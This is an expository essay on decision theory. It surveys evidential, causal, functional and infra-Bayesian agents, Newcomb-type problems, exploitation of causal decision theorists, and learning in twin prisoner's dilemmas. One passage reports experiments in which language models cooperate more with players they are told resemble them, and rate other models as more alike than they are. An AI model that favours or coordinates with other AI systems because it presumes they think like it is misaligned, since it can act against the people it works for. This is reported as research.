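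The robot in the maze badly misread its own act because it treated a random pick as if it had come from a behaviour suited to the maze. If its hypotheses had described how it really chose, turning left would have been equally likely wherever the exit was, and it would have learned nothing about the exit's location from the turn. The example shows that an agent needs an accurate account of how it decides before it can learn from its decisions, not that acts are never evidence.

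### A universe that contains the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combine the agent's hypotheses into a mixture, ρ, which averages all the universes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The mixture provides a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's next act, and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts what the agent will observe if it performs that act.

The agent chooses by looking for the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. This amounts to the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues, which conditions on the next act. Meulemans and colleagues considered intervening on the act instead. They decided against it because conditioning allows new ways to cooperate, and because today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. These are sensible reasons for studying such agents,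 but they don't show that an agent *should* treat its acts as evidence.

The choice matters only if the agent thinks its policy is connected with its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if its starting credences treat the two as independent, it will behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that learns only from observations. They measure the connection in a universe with policy π and environment ν by

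log [w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

In the example above, the friendly policy and the friendly environment each have probability ½, and they occur together with probability ½. The measure is therefore log (½ / ¼), or one bit. Meulemans and colleagues expect such connections to be common, since agents may share an origin or find the same solution to similar problems. A universe with several similar agents is also simpler to describe than one where they all differ, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will consider similar agents more likely.

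Whether the agent's predictions become accurate depends on the "grain of truth" condition, which requires a positive constant C such that, for every history h, ρ(h) is at least C times the true probability of h. The agent meets this condition if it gives the true universe any positive starting probability. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if other agents in the universe are learning too. Its total expected prediction loss in the true universe is also limited. If that universe started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss over all time is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

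The condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on the agent's beliefs. Adding that policy to the agent's list of hypotheses changes the agent's beliefs, and it may then follow a policy that is still not on the list. The list has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the policies that agents using it would adopt. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such lists exist. One construction uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The proof shows that accurate self-prediction is coherent, but nobody could run these agents exactly.

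### How twins learn to cooperate

Game theorists usually expect play to settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Spohn proposed an alternative, the "dependency equilibrium", in which the players' acts may be correlated and each player evaluates an act by its expected utility given that they choose it. Meulemans and colleagues combine this with work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who respond to their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs. In the resulting "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is best according to its own model of the environment, and everything that actually happens agrees with the model's predictions.

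Suppose each twin gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. Each then expects its twin to make the same choice it does, so it expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. These conditional probabilities are the same however small ε is, so Meulemans and colleagues keep them as ε shrinks to zero. Both twins then cooperate, as each predicted, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

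Their main theorem about repeated games assumes that the agents know their own rewards and see each other's actions. If the agents' mixtures have a grain of truth and give every action some probability, then for any margin ε, there is a probability above 1 − ε that their play will be within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium from some round onwards.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical agents that care only about the present round and don't know they are identical. Each starts with credence α that the other is a copy of itself. Otherwise, it thinks, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the policies it considers possible. With the rewards above, cooperating is better once its credence in a copy is more than one half. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn in this way would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection,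 the credence in a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the possible policies defect forever against a defector, and in each round half of the other policies still defecting would stop.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
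| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. Each has learned from a run of matching acts that the other thinks as it does.

If α is only 0.05, however, each twin's credence that the other is a copy never rises above 0.34, however many rounds their moves match. This is because an independent player that always defects would produce the same record. The agents then defect for ever, and this too is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high α.

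### Acts the agent never tries

The suspicious twins could learn more by cooperating, but neither ever thinks it is worth doing. The convergence theorem covers only what happens along the path the agents actually take, so their beliefs about other acts can stay wrong forever.

This problem is severe in a more general setting where agents also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent might never depart from its routine because it believes that any departure would be catastrophic, and so never learn that this belief is false.

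A false belief of this kind can come from correct logic. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code, which makes it search for proofs about what each choice would yield and then make the choice with the better result. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent proved this, it would take the $5, and the part about the $10 would be true because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent that finds the proof early in its search will therefore take the $5.

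This is the "five-and-ten problem", and it has a counterpart for agents that use probabilities. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability zero to taking the $10. The conditional probabilities in EDT then require dividing by zero, and no observation will contradict whatever the agent believes about taking the $10.

One remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent performs each act with some small probability, such as 1%, even when it thinks another act is better. It will eventually take the $10 and learn what the bill is worth. But it will also sometimes do things it correctly believes are disastrous. And a random act may not have the same results as a deliberate one. For example, if the suspicious twins explored independently, each would nearly always find that its twin defected when it cooperated, and would conclude that cooperating is worse than defecting.

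Another remedy is for the agent to search, before it deliberates, for a proof that it will *not* perform some act, and to perform that act immediately if it finds one. A sound proof system can't contain such a proof, since the agent would make its conclusion false. This blocks the argument about the $5, because the agent can no longer prove which bill it would leave behind. The design also guarantees that every option remains a serious possibility, which Levi thought deliberation required.

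The drawback is that the agent must be willing to take any action, even a terrible one, if its proof system is faulty. It also cannot prove what it will do, even when an onlooker could. And because the rule applies only to proofs, an agent that is 99.9% sure it will take the $5 can still be badly wrong about what would happen if it took the $10.

### Meeting many predictors

An agent that has faced reliable predictors hundreds of times, and has tried both options, will have received far more on average from taking one box than from taking both. If it repeats whatever has worked best, it will take one box, without needing a theory of why that works. EDT also recommends taking one box, since these averages are estimates of its expected values. It might therefore seem that any agent would learn to take one box with enough experience of predictors.

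Even an agent that treats its acts as interventions may learn to one-box. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian agent playing against its twin gives some credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its acts. The players' acts keep matching, which supports this hypothesis, and the agent learns to cooperate because it thinks its cooperation *causes* the other player's. In the same way, an agent could come to believe that taking only the opaque box causes it to be filled.

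A CDT agent that knows the predictor fills the box beforehand will reject the hypothesis that its choice affects the contents. So experience gives an agent a reason to one-box only if the agent has not already settled whether its choice has that effect.

The lesson also depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the problem with a visible prize of $1 and a hidden prize of $10. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, but can't foresee which act will result. If its accuracy is R, it predicts one-boxing with probability (2R − 1)p + 1 − R.

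With R = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the opaque box is full half the time whichever act the agent chooses, so one-boxing rounds earn $5 on average and two-boxing rounds earn $6. An agent that compares these averages will shift towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the box less often, until the agent averages about $2 a round. It would have averaged $9 if it had always taken one box. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and others that explains this. In problems of this kind, agents that learn the values of acts can converge only to ratifiable policies, which need not be the best ones. To discover that one-boxing earns more, the agent would have to follow each policy for a while and compare the totals.

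### Preparing for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built and tested an agent for environments that respond to its policy or that its hypotheses fail to describe. The agent follows "infra-Bayesianism", a theory in which an agent can use a set of probability distributions when it has no good grounds for choosing one. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every distribution in the set, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

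When an observation rules out some possibilities, the infra-Bayesian agent records the reward its policy would have earned in them, so that its later evaluations agree with its initial ones. In this respect it resembles an updateless agent.

In the Newcomb test, the expected reward of one-boxing with probability p is

10 × [(2R − 1)p + 1 − R] + (1 − p).

The agent's expected reward increases with p, its probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy R is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and two boxes below it, and earned the best achievable reward.

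Aryal and colleagues present their agent as outperforming classical decision theories, but they compared it with CDT and EDT only by argument, without running either. EDT would have done equally well, since its threshold for these prizes is also 0.55. Aryal and colleagues object that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems. The agent also had nothing to learn, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its success came from evaluating policies instead of acts, and an ordinary agent that maximised the same formula would have chosen the same way.

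Another experiment did involve learning. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the lever that gave a reward more often also had a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepared for the worst. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents that did assign one. The "greedy" agent always took the act with the highest expected reward. The "sampling" agent drew a hypothesis at random and acted as if it were true, much as under the Bayesian control rule. An agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of the expected reward of an agent that knew which world it was in.

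| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its starting probability for a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
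| 1% | Sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

Caution protects an agent that would otherwise act on a badly mistaken starting probability, but it has no advantage over the greedy agent when the greedy agent's probability is right. In mostly safe worlds, caution makes the agent do much worse. But the levers do not respond to the agent's policy, so this experiment gives no evidence about learning to deal with predictors.

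### Language models that are told they are alike

The twins in Meulemans and colleagues' example had to infer their similarity from the history of play. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested what language models do when told how similar they are to the other player. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma with the same rewards as above and instructed each to maximise its own points. The prompt also included a score, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, for how similar the two players are in their reasoning and conclusions. The researchers collected ten answers for each setting.

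With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
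| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |

Suppose a model treats the score as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other player to defect. Its expected points are then 2 × the score if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 more points if the other cooperated, that threshold fell to 20%. As expected, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores.

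The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another model check it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own reward was important throughout, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as in CDT.

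Most of the models were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from one of ten tests, including two that only compared random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised these two as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An evidential decision theorist should object to cooperating because of such a score as strongly as a causal one, since matching coin tosses are no evidence about how the other player will choose.

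The researchers also computed real scores and had the models play each other with those scores. Mutual defection would give an average payoff of 1, and mutual cooperation would give 2. The average was 1.02 when the score was the rate at which two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. It rose to 1.62 when each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself. The models rated themselves as far more alike than their answers were. This helped them cooperate with each other, but a model that overestimates its similarity to other players would lose to one that defects.

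## By what standard is one way of revising the model better than another?

The table compares what the main proposals recommend in five problems. The agent in the transparent version can see the million. In Damascus, the ride to Aleppo has a small cost and the man has no coin to toss. A star marks a verdict that holds only under the assumption in the last column.

| Proposal | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Smoking lesion | Death in Damascus | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Starred verdicts assume that |
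|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain | Stay | Cooperate | – |
| EDT with full self-knowledge | Both boxes* | Both boxes | Smoke* | Stay* | Defect* | Self-knowledge removes the whole correlation, at the same rate for every act |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke | Stay* | Defect | The man expects to leave |
| CDT after deliberation | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke | Either city | Defect | – |
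| Spohn's reflexive model | One box* | One box* | Smoke | Stay* | Cooperate* | An earlier decision explains the forecast, or the match between the twins |
| CDT for an agent that may be simulated | One box* | One box* | Smoke | Randomise* | Cooperate* | The agent can't tell which position it is in, has the same goal in each, and can randomise |
| FDT | One box* | One box* | Smoke | Stay* | Cooperate | The predictor models the agent's reasoning |
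| Barnett's policy-based CDT | One box* | One box* | Smoke* | Stay* | Cooperate* | The policy helped cause the forecast, doesn't include the lesion, and has one source for both twins |
| Updateless choice, conditioning on policies | One box | One box | Abstain | Stay | Cooperate | – |

The Damascus column would change if the agent could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that EDT recommends tossing the coin in this case. Ahmed showed that CDT never recommends paying for it.

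Philosophers often rank theories by whether their verdicts seem right. Sjölander complains that people on both sides do this without saying what it means for a theory to perform well. These intuitions are also unreliable because they change with the story, as Elga (2020) shows in the short play *Newcomb University*.

Professor Causey follows CDT and works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that people will touch it, it shocks them if they do and shocks them slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet and always gets a shock. People who leave the outlets alone, as predicted, never get one.

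Professor Evidentia follows EDT and is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week a device predicted whether she would fire, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted she would not. Firing is therefore evidence that the visitor will have had one shock in total rather than twenty. The visitor remembers last week and begs her not to fire, but Evidentia covers her ears. If she learned what had happened, she would no longer have a reason to fire.

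Both professors seem absurd, but their situations have the same structure, and almost no decision theory implies that both are irrational. Elga thinks the details of the stories mislead us about at least one professor. Defenders of EDT or CDT therefore also need to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting.

### Who ends up richer?

Money seems a more objective test. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. According to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, two-boxing therefore can't be rational, since everyone involved wants only money.

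Causal decision theorists reply that one-boxers and two-boxers had different opportunities. People who face an empty opaque box can leave with nothing or $1,000, and people who face a full one can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Two-boxers therefore take the most they could have got, while one-boxers leave $1,000 behind. Defenders of one-boxing answer that $1,000,000 was available to everyone, since nearly all who take one box get it. The two sides disagree about what counts as available, and average winnings can't show which is right.

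Some causal decision theorists argue that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares object that it punishes people for two-boxing, not for being rational. This distinction is fair, because some problems do reward agents for the theory they follow. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that for any theory, someone could invent a problem that pays agents just for following a different one. No theory can therefore make its followers richest in every problem.

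Wealth doesn't consistently favour any one of the rival theories either. Followers of EDT do badly when the boxes are transparent. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, FDT may recommend taking both boxes. Neal points out that the argument about wealth would then count against FDT as much as against CDT.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

Comparing people who already follow different theories doesn't show that the theories made them rich or poor. Sjölander instead asks which theory a policymaker should promote, for example through education, to make people as well off as possible on average.

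In his framework, a full set of values for the background factors behind a causal graph describes one agent, and the distribution of these values describes a population. The variable D records which theory an agent follows. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), which is what the average utility would be if an intervention set everyone's D to d.

Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory" (PDT). On his definitions, EDT and CDT use average utilities for the population, while PDT tells each agent to maximise what that particular agent would get. Suppose smoking is the better option for 70% of people and abstaining for the other 30%, and everyone gets 1 for choosing their better option and 0 otherwise. If everyone knows these averages and follows CDT, they will all smoke and average 0.7. If everyone follows PDT and knows which group they are in, they will average 1.

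Sjölander proves that PDT scores at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, if two assumptions hold:

- Each agent's model is correct about the quantities its theory uses.
- A theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to.

The result for PDT depends heavily on the first assumption, which requires followers of PDT to know exactly what each act would bring them, while followers of CDT need to know only the averages. People who know which option will turn out best will naturally do better than people who don't, so the theorem gives little guidance on how to choose under uncertainty.

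The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if an agent's theory influences the forecast directly. This could happen if the predictor uses eye movements, body language or brain activity, but not if it uses only age, sex and education. Let Δ be how much the probability of a two-box forecast rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher if Δ is less than the visible prize divided by the hidden one, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the probability rose from 40% to 60%, EDT would average $600,000 and CDT $401,000. If it didn't rise, CDT would average $1,000 more than EDT.

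Sjölander assumes that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts, so PDT ties with CDT here. A theory that tells people to randomise can do better than all three if the forecast responds in the right way to the probabilities they use, as in Neal's case with three simulations.

This standard is clear and explains why the predictor's method matters, but an agent that follows CDT can accept the whole calculation and still take both boxes once the forecast has been made. If a policymaker asked the agent before the forecast which theory to teach, it would recommend one-boxing whenever Δ was large enough, because the teaching would cause more boxes to be full. Sjölander's score is calculated by intervening on the agent's theory, while CDT evaluates an act by intervening on the act. The score can therefore count against two-boxing only if we already think agents should evaluate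 their theories rather than their acts.

Another way to compare whole theories is to make them compete in an evolutionary setting. Topper (2020) does this with FDT in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, and argues that we should adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility. Topper also argues that FDT performs well in classical games.

The winner of such a contest can depend on what the agents know about each other. Suppose agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator). A fraction f of them follow FDT and the rest follow CDT. If they can recognise each other's theories, the FDT agents cooperate only with each other. The FDT agents then average 1 + f and the CDT agents average 1, so FDT spreads.

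If agents can't recognise each other's theories and a fraction f of them use FDT, an FDT agent expects 2f from cooperating and 1 from defecting, since the other FDT agents will do as it does. It therefore cooperates when f is above ½. The CDT agents then average 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f, which is 1 more than the FDT agents get, so CDT spreads until f falls to ½. The FDT agents become less common even though they earn more than they would if they all defected. Under evolution, a theory spreads when its agents earn more than their rivals, which isn't the same as maximising their own expected utility.

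### Taking money from followers of CDT

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT miss out on a fortune but don't lose anything they had. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which followers of CDT make a purchase that leaves them worse off on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomising.

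Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he pays $1 for an average of 75 cents. EDT, FDT and Spohn's theory all recommend declining. Let p₁ and p₂ be a CDT buyer's credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she expected him to buy nothing. He thinks box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it and loses 25 cents on average. Deliberating longer doesn't help, because even when the boxes seem equally good, he values each at $1.50 or more.

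A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and under CDT he treats his later choice on Monday as an event to predict. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

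CDT's advice also changes in Newcomb's problem once the forecast is made, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the boxes. EDT's advice changes once the agent sees into transparent boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about the contents. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday.

The seller needs very little skill at prediction to exploit followers of CDT, though a defender of the theory might say they would be too unpredictable. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she expects the buyer not to buy. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are usually more predictable than this requires. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020. If the buyer were a deterministic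 computer program, a seller who knew its source code could predict it perfectly.

Giving the buyer an unpredictable coin doesn't solve the problem. As in Damascus, CDT never ranks tossing it above whichever option looks better, so the buyer might toss it only to break a tie. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed the coin. CDT would then recommend not tossing it, and he would be back in the original problem.

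Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT so that the agent follows the policy it would have committed to at the start. The buyer then refuses to pay on Monday, but he still buys a box if the problem consists only of Tuesday's sale. The change also makes trivial earlier decisions matter. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might take just one box only because, the day before the predictor examined it, it had decided whether to eat a peppermint. That decision gave it an earlier point from which to choose a policy.

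Imprecise probabilities seem more promising. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, the buyer could judge each option by its worst expected value across several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If each box might be only 25% likely to contain money, buying either one has a worst expected value of −25 cents, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every distribution. The disadvantage is that he buys neither of the boxes for sale, although he knows that at least one of them contains $3.

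EDT can be exploited too. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an honest researcher extracts a large sum from an evidential agent with a message much like the letter about termites. Oesterheld and Conitzer also cite Conitzer's earlier Dutch book against evidential decision theorists in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. If exploitability were enough to refute a theory, both EDT and CDT would fail.

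### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers can tell a one-boxer, "You could have done better", since taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. Ahmed designed the "Newcomb insurance" problem to show that this complaint also applies to followers of CDT. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

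| Plan | Total if the predictor expected one box | Total if it expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is 80% accurate, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5 and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so EDT and CDT both recommend betting "right" once the agent has chosen its boxes. But whichever boxes it chose, the agent would have made $50 more, whatever the forecast, by making the opposite choice and betting "wrong". Since followers of both theories could have done better, Ahmed concludes that the complaint is no reason to prefer CDT.

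Neal replies that nobody could set up this problem without simulating the participants. Suppose a participant follows CDT and intends to bet "wrong", because both plans that end with "right" are dominated. Taking one box is then worth $75, and taking both is worth $(200p − 25), where p is her credence that the predictor expected one box. p rises towards 0.8 as she becomes sure of taking one box and falls towards 0.2 as she becomes sure of taking both. What taking both looks worth to her therefore approaches $135 in the first case and $15 in the second.

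Neal imagines that an agent records her current choice with a button, and that the choice becomes final when a hidden timer runs out. She will keep pressing the button, so her final choice will depend on exactly when that happens. A predictor that relied on statistics could not get that choice right 80% of the time.

The argument is less convincing for a participant who foresees that she will end up betting "right". Whether she leans towards taking one box or both, she expects that choice to have been forecast, which makes it look better. She has no reason to keep changing her mind, so her choice might be quite predictable. Neal doubts that her first impression should settle the matter but doesn't pursue the point.

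If the predictor does simulate participants, Neal thinks CDT agrees with EDT that the participant should take one box and bet "right". Suppose she expects both her real and simulated selves to do this. If she is real, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" instead would gain her $50. If she is simulated, doing so would empty the real participant's box and lose her the bet, for a total loss of $200. Since she doesn't know which she is, she has no reason to think she could have done better.

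Neal wonders whether a similar argument would show that the seller's offer of two boxes is also impossible. This seems harder to show, because that seller can profit from predicting even slightly better than chance. For the argument to work, the buyer's changes of mind would have to make his choice completely unpredictable, and rock-paper-scissors players can't do that even when they try.

### When the laws of nature are the predictor

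If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the early state of the universe already imply what the agent will do. Ahmed and Elga use this to construct a dilemma for CDT, and Fusco (2023) tries to answer that dilemma in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident in a deterministic theory, T. Let H be the claim that the universe began in a state from which T implies that the agent will now raise its hand. The agent considers two decisions:

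- In the *law bet*, raising its hand wins a prize if T is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if T is false.
- In the *Newcomb bet*, the agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and another $1,000 if it keeps its hand down.

In the law bet, the agent seems right to raise its hand, because it believes T. In the Newcomb bet, CDT recommends that the agent keep its hand down, because nothing it does now can affect how the universe began. Elga proved that if the prize for H is large enough, no single set of suppositions about the two acts can justify both choices.

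If T is true and the agent raises its hand, H must be true, so H is at least as likely as T on the supposition that the agent raises its hand. If T is true and the agent keeps its hand down, H must be false, so on that supposition H is no more likely than T is to be false. If the agent stays 99% confident in T on both suppositions, raising its hand is worth at least $990,000 in the Newcomb bet and keeping it down is worth at most $11,000. EDT recommended one-boxing based on the same figures.

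Fusco replies that the agent can start with the same credences in both decisions and end with different ones. She illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. If he starts 75% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. Under Skyrms's model of deliberation, he becomes certain that he will stay.

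In a separate problem, another predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she expected him to stay, and he can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going leaves him $5 better off whatever she predicted, so he becomes certain that he will go. No single set of *final* credences would support both choices, but he never needs one, because facing both offers at once would be a third problem. The payoffs would add up, and going would no longer always be better.

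Fusco treats the law bet and the Newcomb bet in the same way. The agent becomes confident that T predicts a raised hand in the law bet and the opposite in the Newcomb bet. Unlike Skyrms, she would also let the man go to Secaucus in the first problem, since going looks best once he is sure he will go.

The reply works well for the predictors in New Jersey, who could have been wrong, but it is less convincing for laws. Suppose that, in the law bet, the agent has become nearly certain that H is true and that it will raise its hand. To evaluate keeping its hand down, it must suppose that either the past or T is different. If it holds the past fixed, as CDT normally does, then T is almost certainly false, and keeping its hand down would almost certainly win the prize. So even after deliberation, raising its hand isn't better than keeping it down. Fusco holds that she doesn't need to settle whether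 the past or the laws would have been different, but the value of keeping the hand down depends on which it is.

Joyce replied to Ahmed that if T is true, one of the agent's options is impossible, so there is no real decision to make. On this view, the agent can choose as if T were false. This preserves CDT's advice in the Newcomb bet, but in the law bet it seems to mean betting against a theory the agent is 99% sure is true.
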